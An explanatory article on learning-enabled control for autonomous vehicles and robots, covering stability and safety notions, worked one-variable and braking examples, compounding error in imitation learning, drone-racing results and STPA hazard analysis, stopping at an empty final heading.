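# Learning-enabled control: keeping autonomous systems stable and safe under disturbances and edge conditions

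## Learned components, feedback loops, stability and safety

Learning-enabled control uses components trained on data, usually neural networks, inside the feedback systems that steer aircraft, road vehicles, ships and robots. A feedback system, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, repeatedly measures what the machine is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and acts on the difference. When engineers can write every part of such a system as an equation, they can often prove that it will settle where they want it and stay clear of danger. They can't write a trained network in that way, because its behaviour is learned from data. That behaviour is approximate and can be badly wrong on inputs unlike the training examples. Any proof therefore has to rely on a limit on how wrong the network may be, and on other parts of the loop that keep the machine within bounds when the network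 is wrong.

### The loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an airliner or a delivery robot. Sensors measure some of what the plant is doing. Perception software turns the raw measurements (camera images, radar returns) into quantities the controller can use, such as the distance to an obstacle. The controller computes an action from those quantities, and actuators such as motors, brakes and control surfaces apply it to the plant. Each action changes what the sensors measure next, so the system forms a closed loop. Disturbances are influences on the plant that the controller does not set, such as wind.

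Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, write the loop in discrete time steps, numbered by $k$:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k)$$

Here $x$ is the state, the numbers (such as position, speed and tilt) that describe the plant at one moment. $u$ is the action, $w$ is the disturbance, $y$ is the measurement and $v$ is the measurement noise. The controller, or policy, $\pi$ maps measurements to actions.

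The smallest useful example has a single number for its state and a target of zero:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1$$

The state $x$ is like the tilt of a broom balanced on a hand. With no control ($u = 0$), any tilt grows by 20% at each step. Even if the state starts at exactly zero, a steady push of 0.1 moves it to about 2.6 after ten steps and 18.7 after twenty. Planning the actions in advance does not help much, since any error that the disturbance introduces still grows by 20% a step. Feedback does help. If the controller measures $x$ and applies $u_k = -0.7\,x_k$, the loop becomes $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k$, so each step halves the deviation and adds at most 0.1.

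### Where learned components enter

*Assured Autonomy*, a programme description from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behaviour "is driven by 'background knowledge' acquired and updated through a 'learning process'" while it operates in changing and unstructured surroundings. A machine with one or more of these components is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system. DARPA deliberately kept this working definition broad. It covers an image classifier, a policy trained by trial and error, and an algorithm that learns how the plant moves.

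Learned components are most familiar in perception, where a network receives a camera image and returns the position of a pedestrian or the edge of a taxiway. Nobody has managed to write satisfactory rules for this by hand. The dynamics model, which the controller uses to predict how the plant will respond, can also include a learned component. Schoellig and colleagues write the model as a sum, $\hat f = \hat f_n + \hat f_l$, of a nominal part taken from known physics and a part learned from data, which makes up for what the physics leaves out. A network can also replace the whole controller as the policy, or it can monitor the other components, for instance by flagging images unlike anything in the training set.

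Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, to steer one aircraft around another. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions in simulation and adjusts the network towards those that score higher, and ran about a million encounters in a simplified two-dimensional world. Connecting the network's output directly to the vehicle's controller was unreliable and caused oscillations, because the real dynamics differed from the simplified ones. They instead had the network fly the simplified aircraft in simulation, turned the resulting path into waypoints 20 seconds apart, and gave those to the existing flight controller, which corrected for the differences using ordinary feedback.

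In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the policy avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time, and in 2021 the team demonstrated the system live with a Cessna 208. The simulated task was made easier because the other aircraft never reacted and the policy received exact positions. Even with these advantages, the policy failed 2% of the time, which Osipychev and colleagues judged too often for the system to work alone, so they called for an added safety layer. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes such a layer on a Boeing test aircraft, where a run-time monitor compares the network's avoidance plan with one from a conventional backup planner and selects between them.

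The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the usual reason for accepting learned components, which is their flexibility in "open worlds" such as unmapped roads where obstacles and vehicles behave in ways nobody has modelled. The report adds that training rarely brings a network's error to zero even on its own training data, and that zero error there would guarantee nothing about new data. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent, while the standards for critical software contemplate failure rates below one in a billion. The two rates are only loosely comparable, since a mislabelled photograph is not an accident and a vehicle sees an obstacle in many frames before reaching it. But these differences do not make up for the gap, which is so large that the National Academies consider it essentially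 impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the briefing that opened DARPA's programme to bidders, compares two braking systems that may use identical brakes but differ in what sends the command. In manual brake-by-wire, the driver's pedal sends an electrical command to the brakes, and engineers can provide safety assurance for the system. In automatic braking to avoid a collision, the command comes from a system with a vision sensor, a trained perception network and a controller that learns the vehicle's dynamics. According to Neema, engineers could not provide safety assurance for this second system.

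### Stability

Stability concerns an equilibrium $\bar x$, a state in which the loop remains if nothing disturbs it. In the one-variable loop that is zero. Following Schoellig and colleagues, the equilibrium is stable if there is a radius $r > 0$ and a function $\gamma$ such that every start within $r$ of $\bar x$ satisfies

$$\|x_k - \bar x\| \le \gamma(\|x_0 - \bar x\|) \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0$$

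The function $\gamma$ must be continuous and strictly increasing, with $\gamma(0) = 0$. Under this definition, a stable system that starts near its target stays near it, and the closer it starts, the closer it stays. The deviation need not shrink, so a frictionless pendulum that swings slightly about its lowest point forever is stable.

Asymptotic stability adds convergence. The bound now depends on time as well:

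$$\|x_k - \bar x\| \le \beta(\|x_0 - \bar x\|, k)$$

where $\beta$ increases with the starting deviation and falls to zero as $k$ grows. With no disturbance the example gives $|x_k| = 0.5^k |x_0|$, so $\beta(r,k) = 0.5^k r$. The starting states from which a system converges form its region of attraction. For this loop that region is the whole number line, a luxury that real plants with limited actuators seldom allow.

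Under wind or any other persistent disturbance, convergence to the exact target is too much to ask. Input-to-state stability is the notion that replaces it. Eduardo Sontag introduced it in 1989, and Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, ranks it among the most influential concepts in the theory of perturbed nonlinear systems. The condition is

$$\|x_k - \bar x\| \le \beta(\|x_0 - \bar x\|, k) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{0 \le j < k} \|w_j\|\Big)$$

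The first term is the fading effect of the starting point. The second is the lasting effect of the disturbance, which depends only on the largest disturbance so far. Sontag's informal requirement for a loop with inputs is that small inputs should lead to small outputs, with only a small overshoot on the way.

For the one-variable loop the arithmetic takes one line. Each disturbance enters at full size and halves at every later step, so

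$$|x_k| \le 0.5^k |x_0| + 0.1\,(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) \le 0.5^k |x_0| + \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.5}$$

and the last term is 0.2. From a start at 1, the worst possible sequence runs 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and on down towards 0.2. If the disturbance were half as large, the final deviation would be half as large as well.

Schoellig and colleagues count a learned model's error as part of $w$, together with the wind. A proof of input-to-state stability can therefore use an imperfect model, provided its error has a known bound. That condition is demanding for a network, whose error may have no useful bound away from its training data. If the disturbance is random and has no hard limit, the theory instead bounds the average squared deviation, and rare large excursions remain possible.

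Nobody can check infinitely many trajectories one by one. The standard way round this is a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It is a function $V$ that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction: zero at the bottom, positive elsewhere, always falling. Formally, $V$ must lie between two increasing functions of the distance from the equilibrium,

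$$\alpha_1(\|x - \bar x\|) \le V(x) \le \alpha_2(\|x - \bar x\|)$$

and must drop at each step by an amount that depends on that distance:

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) \le -\alpha_3(\|x_k - \bar x\|)$$

Each $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases without limit. If such a $V$ exists, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. This condition is much easier to check than a claim about all future time because it involves only a single step. For the undisturbed example, $V(x) = x^2$ works, since each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value. With the disturbance, $V(x) = |x|$ is more convenient. It changes by at most $-0.5|x_k| + |w_k|$, so it must fall whenever $|x_k|$ exceeds 0.2, the same figure as before. The corresponding test for general input-to-state stability adds a term $\sigma(\|w_k\|)$ to the right-hand side. However, there is no general method for finding $V$ when the loop is nonlinear,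 and a network in the loop makes it nonlinear.

Training alone does not prove that a controller is stable or safe. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy without a model of the plant, as "none intrinsic".

### Safety

In control theory, a system is safe if it never breaks its constraints, written as $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$ for every $k$. Stability describes where the system stays or settles, while safety rules out certain states on the way there and afterwards. Neither implies the other. If the one-variable loop had to keep $|x|$ below 0.15, it would be as stable as before but unsafe, because a steady disturbance can hold the state close to 0.2. Now suppose the limit is 1 and the controller does nothing until $|x|$ exceeds 0.7, when it applies $-0.7x$. From inside 0.7, the state can reach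 at most $1.2 \times 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.94$ in magnitude, and from anywhere between 0.7 and 1, the next step brings it back to 0.6 or less. The system therefore always stays safe, but it is not stable, since any small deviation from zero grows until it passes 0.7.

A vehicle approaching an obstacle brings out a further difficulty. Let $d$ be the gap in metres and $v$ the speed, here 20 m/s, and let the brakes slow the vehicle by up to 5 m/s². The constraint is that the gap must not fall below zero. With no disturbance, a vehicle at speed $v$ needs

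$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} = \frac{400}{10} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, which takes four seconds. At a gap of 30 metres the vehicle still meets its constraint, comfortably as it might seem. It will nevertheless crash. Full braking from that moment brings it to the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s, and no controller, learned or otherwise, can do better with those brakes. Some states satisfy the constraint today and make a violation unavoidable tomorrow, so checking the constraint at each instant is not enough. Many of the 2% of failures in the experiment of Osipychev and colleagues look like this: the two aircraft began so close, and at such an angle, that the conflict was already inevitable when the policy took over.

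What a designer needs is an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. For a loop with a fixed controller, a set $S$ is forward invariant if

$$x_0 \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x_k \in S \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0$$

and, where there are disturbances, if this holds for every disturbance within the stated bound. Safety follows when the system starts in such a set and the whole set lies within the constraints. In the one-variable loop the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is invariant, because half of 0.2 plus 0.1 is 0.2 again. The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is not: a state at 0.1 can move to 0.15 in one step.

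When the action is still to be chosen, the corresponding notion is a control invariant set. From every state in such a set, at least one permitted action keeps the system inside. For the vehicle, this is the set of states with $d \ge v^2/10$. Each metre travelled under full braking shortens both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by one metre, so the margin $d - v^2/10$ stays constant until the vehicle stops. A vehicle with a non-negative margin can therefore always keep it. Delay, a slippery road or an error in the measured gap would each reduce the margin, and the set would have to be smaller to allow for them. A safety filter, a module that passes a proposed action if it is safe and otherwise changes it, relies on a set of this kind.

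Safety engineers also define safety in terms of risk. The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk, a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, is below what society tolerates in that setting. They do not treat safety as absolute or as a yes-or-no property. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. An invariant set guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40, and the proof no longer holds. The risk figure should therefore include the probability that the assumptions fail, which is often the hardest number to obtain for learned components.

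### Continual assurance

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in August 2017 to address this problem (DARPA, 2017). Developers customarily gathered evidence of safety before deployment, through a rigorous development process and system tests, and did not reassess it afterwards. DARPA objected that the standards behind this practice assumed a human in the loop and a system that does not learn once in service. More testing was not a realistic solution. Neema's briefing cited a RAND Corporation estimate that proving a driverless car safe through road tests would take 11 billion miles and 500 years, and cost 6 billion dollars.

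The programme's alternative was continual assurance, in which engineers provisionally establish safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance as the system and its surroundings change. Neema called the design-time part "conditional evidence". In the one-variable loop, for example, the proof that $x$ settles within 0.2 assumes that $|w| \le 0.1$. During operation, a monitor can calculate the actual disturbance as $x_{k+1} - 1.2x_k - u_k$. If its magnitude exceeds 0.1, the proof no longer applies and something else has to take over. The programme divided the work among tools for design and verification, monitors that enforce limits and detect changes in the data, and a formal safety argument that software re-evaluates during operation. Its illustrative targets were to go from verifying systems with 20 state dimensions and one or two learned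 components to verifying systems with 100 dimensions and up to six learned components, and to reduce the computing overhead of monitoring from 50% to 10% of the system's normal use.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports the first 18 months of work. On a small test aircraft taxiing with a camera, the monitors detected an obstacle and triggered a route around it. When the camera image became noisy or blocked, they stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. HRL Laboratories fitted a military ground vehicle with a monitor that measured how far the system had departed from the mathematical model used in its proofs. A third group worked on an undersea vehicle that had to inspect structures on the seabed without a map. DARPA was describing a programme it funded and gave no failure rates, and Neema said that important work remained before any of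 the technology could be deployed. The aircraft test also relied on stopping as a safe response, which is not an option in flight.

Later work has moved closer to systems that learn in service. In late 2025 Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, demonstrated a controller called FALCON under another DARPA programme, Learning Introspective Control. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Demonstrates AI-Enabled Control Systems for Enhanced Maritime Safety* (2026), FALCON changes its own control law in real time to cope with rough conditions and system failures. In the one-variable loop, this would mean varying the factor −0.7 during operation. With a factor of −0.1 the state grows by a tenth at every step, so a proof for the original value does not cover the new one, and the assurance has to be updated as each change happens.

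## Why an accurate learned component can still make the loop fail

The one-variable loop can fail even if the factor stays at −0.7. The law $u_k = -0.7x_k$ assumes the controller has the true state, but a real controller has only a measurement of it. If a neural network supplies the measurement, its errors and computing time become part of the loop. If a network replaces the control law, its actions also determine which states it encounters next. Developers usually test a network by comparing its outputs with correct answers on a fixed set of recorded data, but this can miss all of these effects.

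### Measurement error

Suppose the network returns $y_k = x_k + e_k$, where $e_k$ is its error. The controller applies $-0.7y_k$, and the loop becomes

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k - 0.7\,e_k + w_k$$

An error of at most 0.1 acts like an extra disturbance of at most 0.07. Adding this to the original disturbance bound of 0.1 gives 0.17, so the final bound rises from 0.2 to 0.17/0.5 = 0.34. The loop is less precise but still stable, and a better network would narrow the bound.

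An error that grows with the state is more dangerous. Let $e_k = \delta_k x_k$, with $|\delta_k| \le c$. Then

$$x_{k+1} = (0.5 - 0.7\,\delta_k)\,x_k + w_k$$

The worst case is a network that underestimates the tilt, because the controller then corrects too little. The factor in brackets reaches 1 when $c = 0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71, and above that value a persistent underestimate makes the loop unstable. Below it, the final bound is $0.1/(0.5 - 0.7c)$, which is already 0.67 at $c = 0.5$.

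An average error score does not separate these cases. Suppose the test data come from quiet operation, with a typical tilt of 0.05. A network that underestimates every tilt by 80% has an average error of only 0.04 on these data, while one that is always off by 0.1 has an average error of 0.1. But the first network performs worse in the loop, where deviations grow by 6% a step. With the second, they stay within 0.34. Engineers can design a controller around a known bound on the perception error, but an average error does not give them that bound.

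### Delay

Larger networks are often more accurate and take longer to run. If the measurement arrives one step late, the undisturbed loop is

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k - 0.7\,x_{k-1}$$

Substituting $x_k = z^k$ gives $z^2 - 1.2z + 0.7 = 0$. Both roots have size $\sqrt{0.7}$, about 0.84, which is below 1, so the deviations die out with some oscillation. With two steps of delay (a tenth of a second in a loop that runs 20 times a second), the equation is $z^3 - 1.2z^2 + 0.7 = 0$. Its largest roots have size 1.06, so the loop is unstable. After a push moves the state from 0 to 1, the state swings to 1.44, then to −1.92, then to 2.78, because each correction is based on a tilt that has already changed.

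In this calculation, an immediate measurement with errors up to 0.1 keeps the state within 0.34 under the worst disturbances. With an exact measurement that is one step late, the state can reach about 0.59, and with an exact measurement that is two steps late, there is no bound. Replacing a fast, rough network with a slow, precise one can therefore make a working loop fail.

A designer who knows about the delay may still be able to keep the loop stable. With two steps of delay, weakening the factor from −0.7 to −0.3 makes the loop stable again, with the largest roots at a magnitude of about 0.84, although each correction is much gentler. The right controller depends on how slow the network is, so the designer needs to choose the two together.

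### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

Many learned policies come from imitation learning. An expert, such as a human driver or a trusted but slow controller, operates the plant, and a network learns to copy the recorded actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with states as inputs and the expert's actions as target outputs.

Take $u_k = -0.7x_k$ as the expert. Starting from zero, it keeps the state within 0.2, so the recordings contain no larger states. Suppose the trained network applies $-0.7x_k + 0.01$ on the recorded range and holds its last value of −0.13 for any larger positive tilt. Its error on every recorded state is 0.01. Under a steady push of 0.1, the state goes through 0.11, 0.165 and 0.1925, then passes 0.2 at the fourth step. The held action is then too weak to stop the state from growing, and it reaches 0.5 by step 14 and 2.3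 by step 24. Under the same push, the expert never lets the state exceed 0.2.

Researchers call this compounding error. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates Ross and Bagnell's 2010 result that, in the classic setting, the imitator's loss relative to the expert is at most $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. Roughly, the imitator has a chance $\epsilon$ of making a mistake at each of $T$ steps, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ later steps. This older bound made the problem look manageable, because enough data can offset quadratic growth.

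*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that this reassurance does not extend to robots. The quadratic bound counts any difference from the expert's action as a mistake. A network can reproduce an expert's chess move exactly, but it will almost never reproduce a steering angle exactly, so it makes a mistake at almost every step.

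The assumptions of their main theorem look favourable. The plant and the expert are smooth and free of randomness. The plant is stable with no control at all, and also under the expert, in a strong sense known as exponential incremental input-to-state stability. For any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

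with $C \ge 1$ and $0 < \rho < 1$, so the effect of any past difference fades exponentially. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. It does not know the plant's dynamics and cannot experiment or ask the expert for more. Its policy must be "simple", which means a smooth function of the current state, plus at most some random noise whose distribution is the same in every state.

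Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems in which some algorithm can always reduce the error on the expert's own states to a constant times $\epsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$, where $s$ and $k$ are fixed numbers that set how fast the expert can be learned. Yet for every algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one problem in the family gives an expected error in operation of at least

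$$C_2 \min\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\}$$

Here $C_2$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the learned policy may be. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for a task of 100 steps and about 17,000 for one of 200. The exponential growth stops at the fixed level $1/(ML^2)$. Below that level, halving $\epsilon_n$ with more data offsets the growth from only 14 more steps.

The loop can fail because the plant's dynamics are uncertain. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a scalar system with an unknown sign. Using the growth factor from the one-variable loop, the system is $x_{k+1} = \pm 1.2\,x_k + u_k$. Near zero, any smooth policy meant to hold the state there behaves like $u = Kx$, so each step multiplies the state by $K + 1.2$ or $K - 1.2$, depending on the sign. These factors differ by 2.4, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, and the state must grow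 for at least one of the signs. The theorem itself uses a subtler construction with two plants, each of which would settle without control. The demonstrations from both look the same, and any smooth policy that copies them closely destabilises one of the plants.

This worst-case result proves that such problems exist, but not how common they are among real machines. It also assumes that the dynamics are unknown. If they were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that stabilise the plant. Aircraft and car makers usually know a good part of the dynamics, though rarely all of them.

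In simulation, the constructed system behaved as the theorem predicts. As training went on, behaviour cloning's error on held-out expert data fell, but its closed-loop performance worsened. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the plant settles by itself unless something systematically pushes it away.

For plants that are unstable without control, a companion theorem covers every algorithm, simple or not, with a growth factor of $2^H$. It applies only if the number of state dimensions rises with the logarithm of $H$ (about 43 dimensions for 100 steps), so it does not cover a loop with one variable. In such a loop, a policy that changes with time can avoid this exponential growth. In the example with the unknown sign, alternating between $-1.2x$ and $+1.2x$ brings the state to exactly zero within two steps, whichever sign is correct.

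### Remedies for compounding error

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for data aggregation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a loop in which you run the learned policy, ask the expert for the correct action in the states the policy reached, add those answers to the training data, and retrain. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compared DAgger with reinforcement learning on tasks where the policy has only partial information about the state, and DAgger performed best on all of them. DAgger requires running an imperfect policy and keeping an expert available to correct it.

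Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that two practices already common in robotics can work without going back to the expert. In action chunking, the network outputs a short sequence of actions, which the robot carries out in full before the network receives a new measurement. If the plant is stable by itself, errors fade during each chunk, and the network has fewer opportunities to amplify its earlier errors. With long enough chunks, the squared error in operation is at most a constant multiple of the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The proof assumes that each chunk corresponds to a policy that is stable on some internal model of the plant, even an inaccurate one.

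Chunking would be the wrong choice for the one-variable loop, where any error grows by 20% a step until the next measurement. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in simulation. Executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate of a robot arm hanging up a tool, but chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a running robot that is unstable without feedback.

Zhang and colleagues propose noise injection for unstable plants. The expert operates the plant while random noise disturbs each action, and the recording keeps the action the expert intended. The noise enters through the same channel as the network's later errors, so it pushes the plant towards the states those errors would cause. In the one-variable loop, noise of up to 0.1 spreads the demonstrations out to 0.4. A network that is accurate to 0.01 over that range keeps the state within 0.22, and the runaway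 does not start. The theorem assumes an equal mixture of clean and noisy demonstrations and a smooth plant that an expert can stabilise. Under these conditions, the error in operation grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. In the experiments, noise injection worked about as well as DAgger. Zhang and colleagues concede that random noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. Disturbing a pilot's commands near the ground would also need its own safety case.

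The stability condition behind action chunking may also hold less often than the method's popularity suggests. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested it on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action, about as large as the trained policy's typical error, and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank over up to 24 steps. The result was unclear in most states. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy react at every step rarely turned growth into clear decay. The tasks included the tool-hanging task on which Zhang and colleagues saw a benefit, so chunking may help there partly for other reasons. The study is a single-author preprint and included no hardware tests.

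### The argument for an enclosing loop

Accuracy does pay once something else secures stability. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the loop with the learned policy satisfies the incremental stability condition, then

$$\text{error in operation} \le \frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2 + L) \times \text{total error on the expert's states}$$

where $L$ again limits the steepness of the policy. Suppose a learned policy no steeper than the expert keeps the one-variable loop contracting by half at each step. Then $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $L = 0.7$, so the multiplier is 5.4 for a task of any length. Improving the network by a factor of ten improves this guarantee by a factor of ten. If the condition fails, the guarantee disappears, and a low error on recorded data does not bring it back.

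A conventional controller around the network can provide that stability. In the chunking analysis, the network outputs desired positions for a robot arm's gripper and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, so the system the network commands is stable. Similarly, the aircraft policy of Osipychev and colleagues became usable once it sent waypoints to the existing flight controller. The enclosing loop limits how far an error can propagate before something corrects it, but it does not make the network more accurate.

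In a 2025 report covering knowledge up to the end of 2024, the National Academies take a similar position from a safety engineering perspective. They criticise machine-learning research for studying the performance of components almost entirely "in isolation". Because learning alone cannot reach the error rates that critical systems require, the committee advises engineers to improve the system around the component. They can add radar or lidar for cases where the camera fails, or have the component estimate its uncertainty on each input and engage a safeguard when it is high.

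The committee also points out that developers have little to check a learned component against, because its training examples take the place of the written specification a conventional component would have. Developers cannot verify before deployment that those examples vary in every way that will matter. The committee therefore asks for an "outer loop" that detects unfamiliar situations, collects data on them and retrains the system.

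One of its findings is that learned components need verified accuracy throughout the conditions in which the system operates. This requirement would rule out the network with the misleading 0.04 score, provided it covered large tilts as well as small ones. It would still allow the network that is exact but two steps late, so the system also needs a limit on delay and a controller designed for both the verified accuracy and that limit.

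### Drone racing and the case for learning without proofs

Control engineers have made this argument for years, while policies with no stability proof have outperformed their controllers. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with optimal control at flying a small drone through a fixed sequence of gates as fast as possible. Optimal control computes actions by optimising over an explicit model of the plant.

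Song and colleagues chose two strong optimal-control methods. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible path in advance, which takes hours, and then follows it. Contouring control plans during the flight, balancing progress along a reference path against distance from it. All three controllers used the same simple model of the drone. In simulation, the researchers flew each one from 50 random starting positions with a 40-millisecond delay, first on the simple model with varied thrust and drag, then on a more realistic aerodynamic model. They then flew the real drone. The figures give the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

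| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | no lap, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no lap, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was fastest when it worked. But a time-optimal path uses all the available thrust, leaving none for corrections, and the real drone crashed immediately after launch. The learned policy was about 0.2 seconds slower on the simple model but far more reliable in every setting. After training only in simulation, for minutes on a standard workstation, it outraced three professional pilots.

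Song and colleagues then looked for the reason. A policy trained to follow the same reference path under the same cost function as the optimal controller followed the path less closely than the controller did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. A policy trained instead to make progress through the gates kept a wider margin from the gate edges and completed the course on the realistic model, where the path-following policy failed. They conclude that reinforcement learning performed better because it could optimise a better objective, the task itself, without relying on a planned path.

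This is strong evidence that a controller built on an explicit model is not automatically more robust. Reinforcement learning also avoids much of the compounding error of imitation learning, because the policy trains on the states its own actions produce, at least to the extent that the simulator is accurate. The learned policy was itself a feedback controller, so the experiment is not evidence against feedback.

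The result is weaker evidence about safety. The learned policy failed on 15% of its real flights, which is acceptable for a racing drone but for few systems that carry people. Optimal control could also be made more reliable by flying slower. An earlier team had limited the thrust available to trajectory tracking and completed every flight, at 6.12 seconds a lap. That was 0.77 seconds slower than the learned policy, which is a serious loss in a race but would be acceptable in most other settings.

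The advantage of a learned controller may also be narrow. According to the National Academies, a learned racing drone beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human pilots easily outperformed it after a small change to the track. The committee cites Song and colleagues for this result, although it may have meant a different learned drone, Swift. In their 2026 tutorial, Schoellig and colleagues say deep reinforcement learning has made it possible to tackle control problems that are high-dimensional or not smooth. They still want to combine it closely with control theory, because methods that rely on data alone often struggle to meet strict safety requirements.

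The main objection to the racing results is that they don't show how the policy handles rare conditions. Fifty simulated flights without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. Training also tends to neglect rare conditions, because reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward. A gust that strikes once in 100,000 flights and wipes out the policy's entire reward for that flight lowers the average by only 0.001%, so training will do little to prepare the policy for it. The fifty test flights would almost certainly not include the gust either.

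## Setting the operating limits, disturbances and safety requirement

Before anyone can design or test a drone's controller, somebody has to decide whether the drone must survive a gust that comes once in 100,000 flights. "Works safely" is too vague to prove, so engineers replace it with a set of permitted states, a set of disturbances that the control loop must withstand, and operating limits. The operating limits are the stated range of conditions (speeds, loads, weather, roads) in which the system is meant to work. The car industry calls this range the operational design domain.

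For a linear plant, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the condition that ties these together. A set of states $\Omega$ is robust control invariant if

$$\text{for all } x \in \Omega \text{ there exists } u \in \mathcal{U} \text{ such that } Ax + Bu + w \in \Omega \text{ for all } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of actions the actuators can deliver, $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of disturbances, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the plant. The order of the phrases matters because the controller commits to an action before it knows the disturbance, so that one action has to work against everything in $\mathcal{W}$. If no such set fits inside the permitted states, no controller can meet the requirement and the designer has to relax something.

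The braking vehicle had a set of this kind, $d \ge v^2/10$, but with no disturbance in it. Now let an adverse acceleration of up to 1 m/s² push the vehicle forward, which is roughly what a 10% downhill slope does. The brakes still deliver 5 m/s², so in the worst case 4 m/s² is left for slowing down, and from 20 m/s the vehicle needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times (5 - 1)} = \frac{400}{8} = 50 \text{ metres}$$

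instead of 40. The safe set shrinks to $d \ge v^2/8$. A designer who can't spare the extra 10 metres could keep the gap at 40 and cap the speed at 17.9 m/s. Either way the operating limits now have to include a maximum slope, because the calculation does not cover a steeper road.

### From losses to constraints

Some safety constraints are obvious, such as that a car must not hit the obstacle in front of it. Engineers use hazard analysis to find less obvious ones. A common form is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, which works backwards from the losses people want to avoid. As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it, the analyst lists the hazards that could lead to those losses and inverts each one into a constraint. Each constraint needs a controller to enforce it, and the analyst proposes a new controller where none exists.

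In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest under a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The losses they consider range from injury to a failed delivery. One hazard is that the drone comes too close to an obstacle, and inverting it gives the constraint that the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres away. Under Leveson's rules, a hazard must be a state of the system itself, so strong wind enters the analysis later, as one of the conditions that can cause the hazard.

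The next step in STPA is to ask how a control action could lead to the hazard. For obstacle avoidance, Senczyszyn and colleagues list failing to avoid an obstacle, avoiding when nothing is there, avoiding too late and avoiding too weakly. They could not look for these failures inside the network, so they examined the drone's flights. The drone got past a single tree in every flight in still air and in wind of 2.25 m/s, in 95% of flights at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. They concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s.

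That last figure is an operating limit and, unlike many, it can be traced through the analysis. An engineer might still reasonably refuse to fly on it, because a 95% success rate means that one flight in twenty failed at the edge of the approved range. The drone also broke the 0.25-metre constraint in still air, though it didn't hit anything. The limit is therefore based only on the success rate and leaves out the constraint from the hazard analysis. Senczyszyn and colleagues added a penalty for flying too close and extra training in wind, but left the results for later work.

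### Harm without a fault

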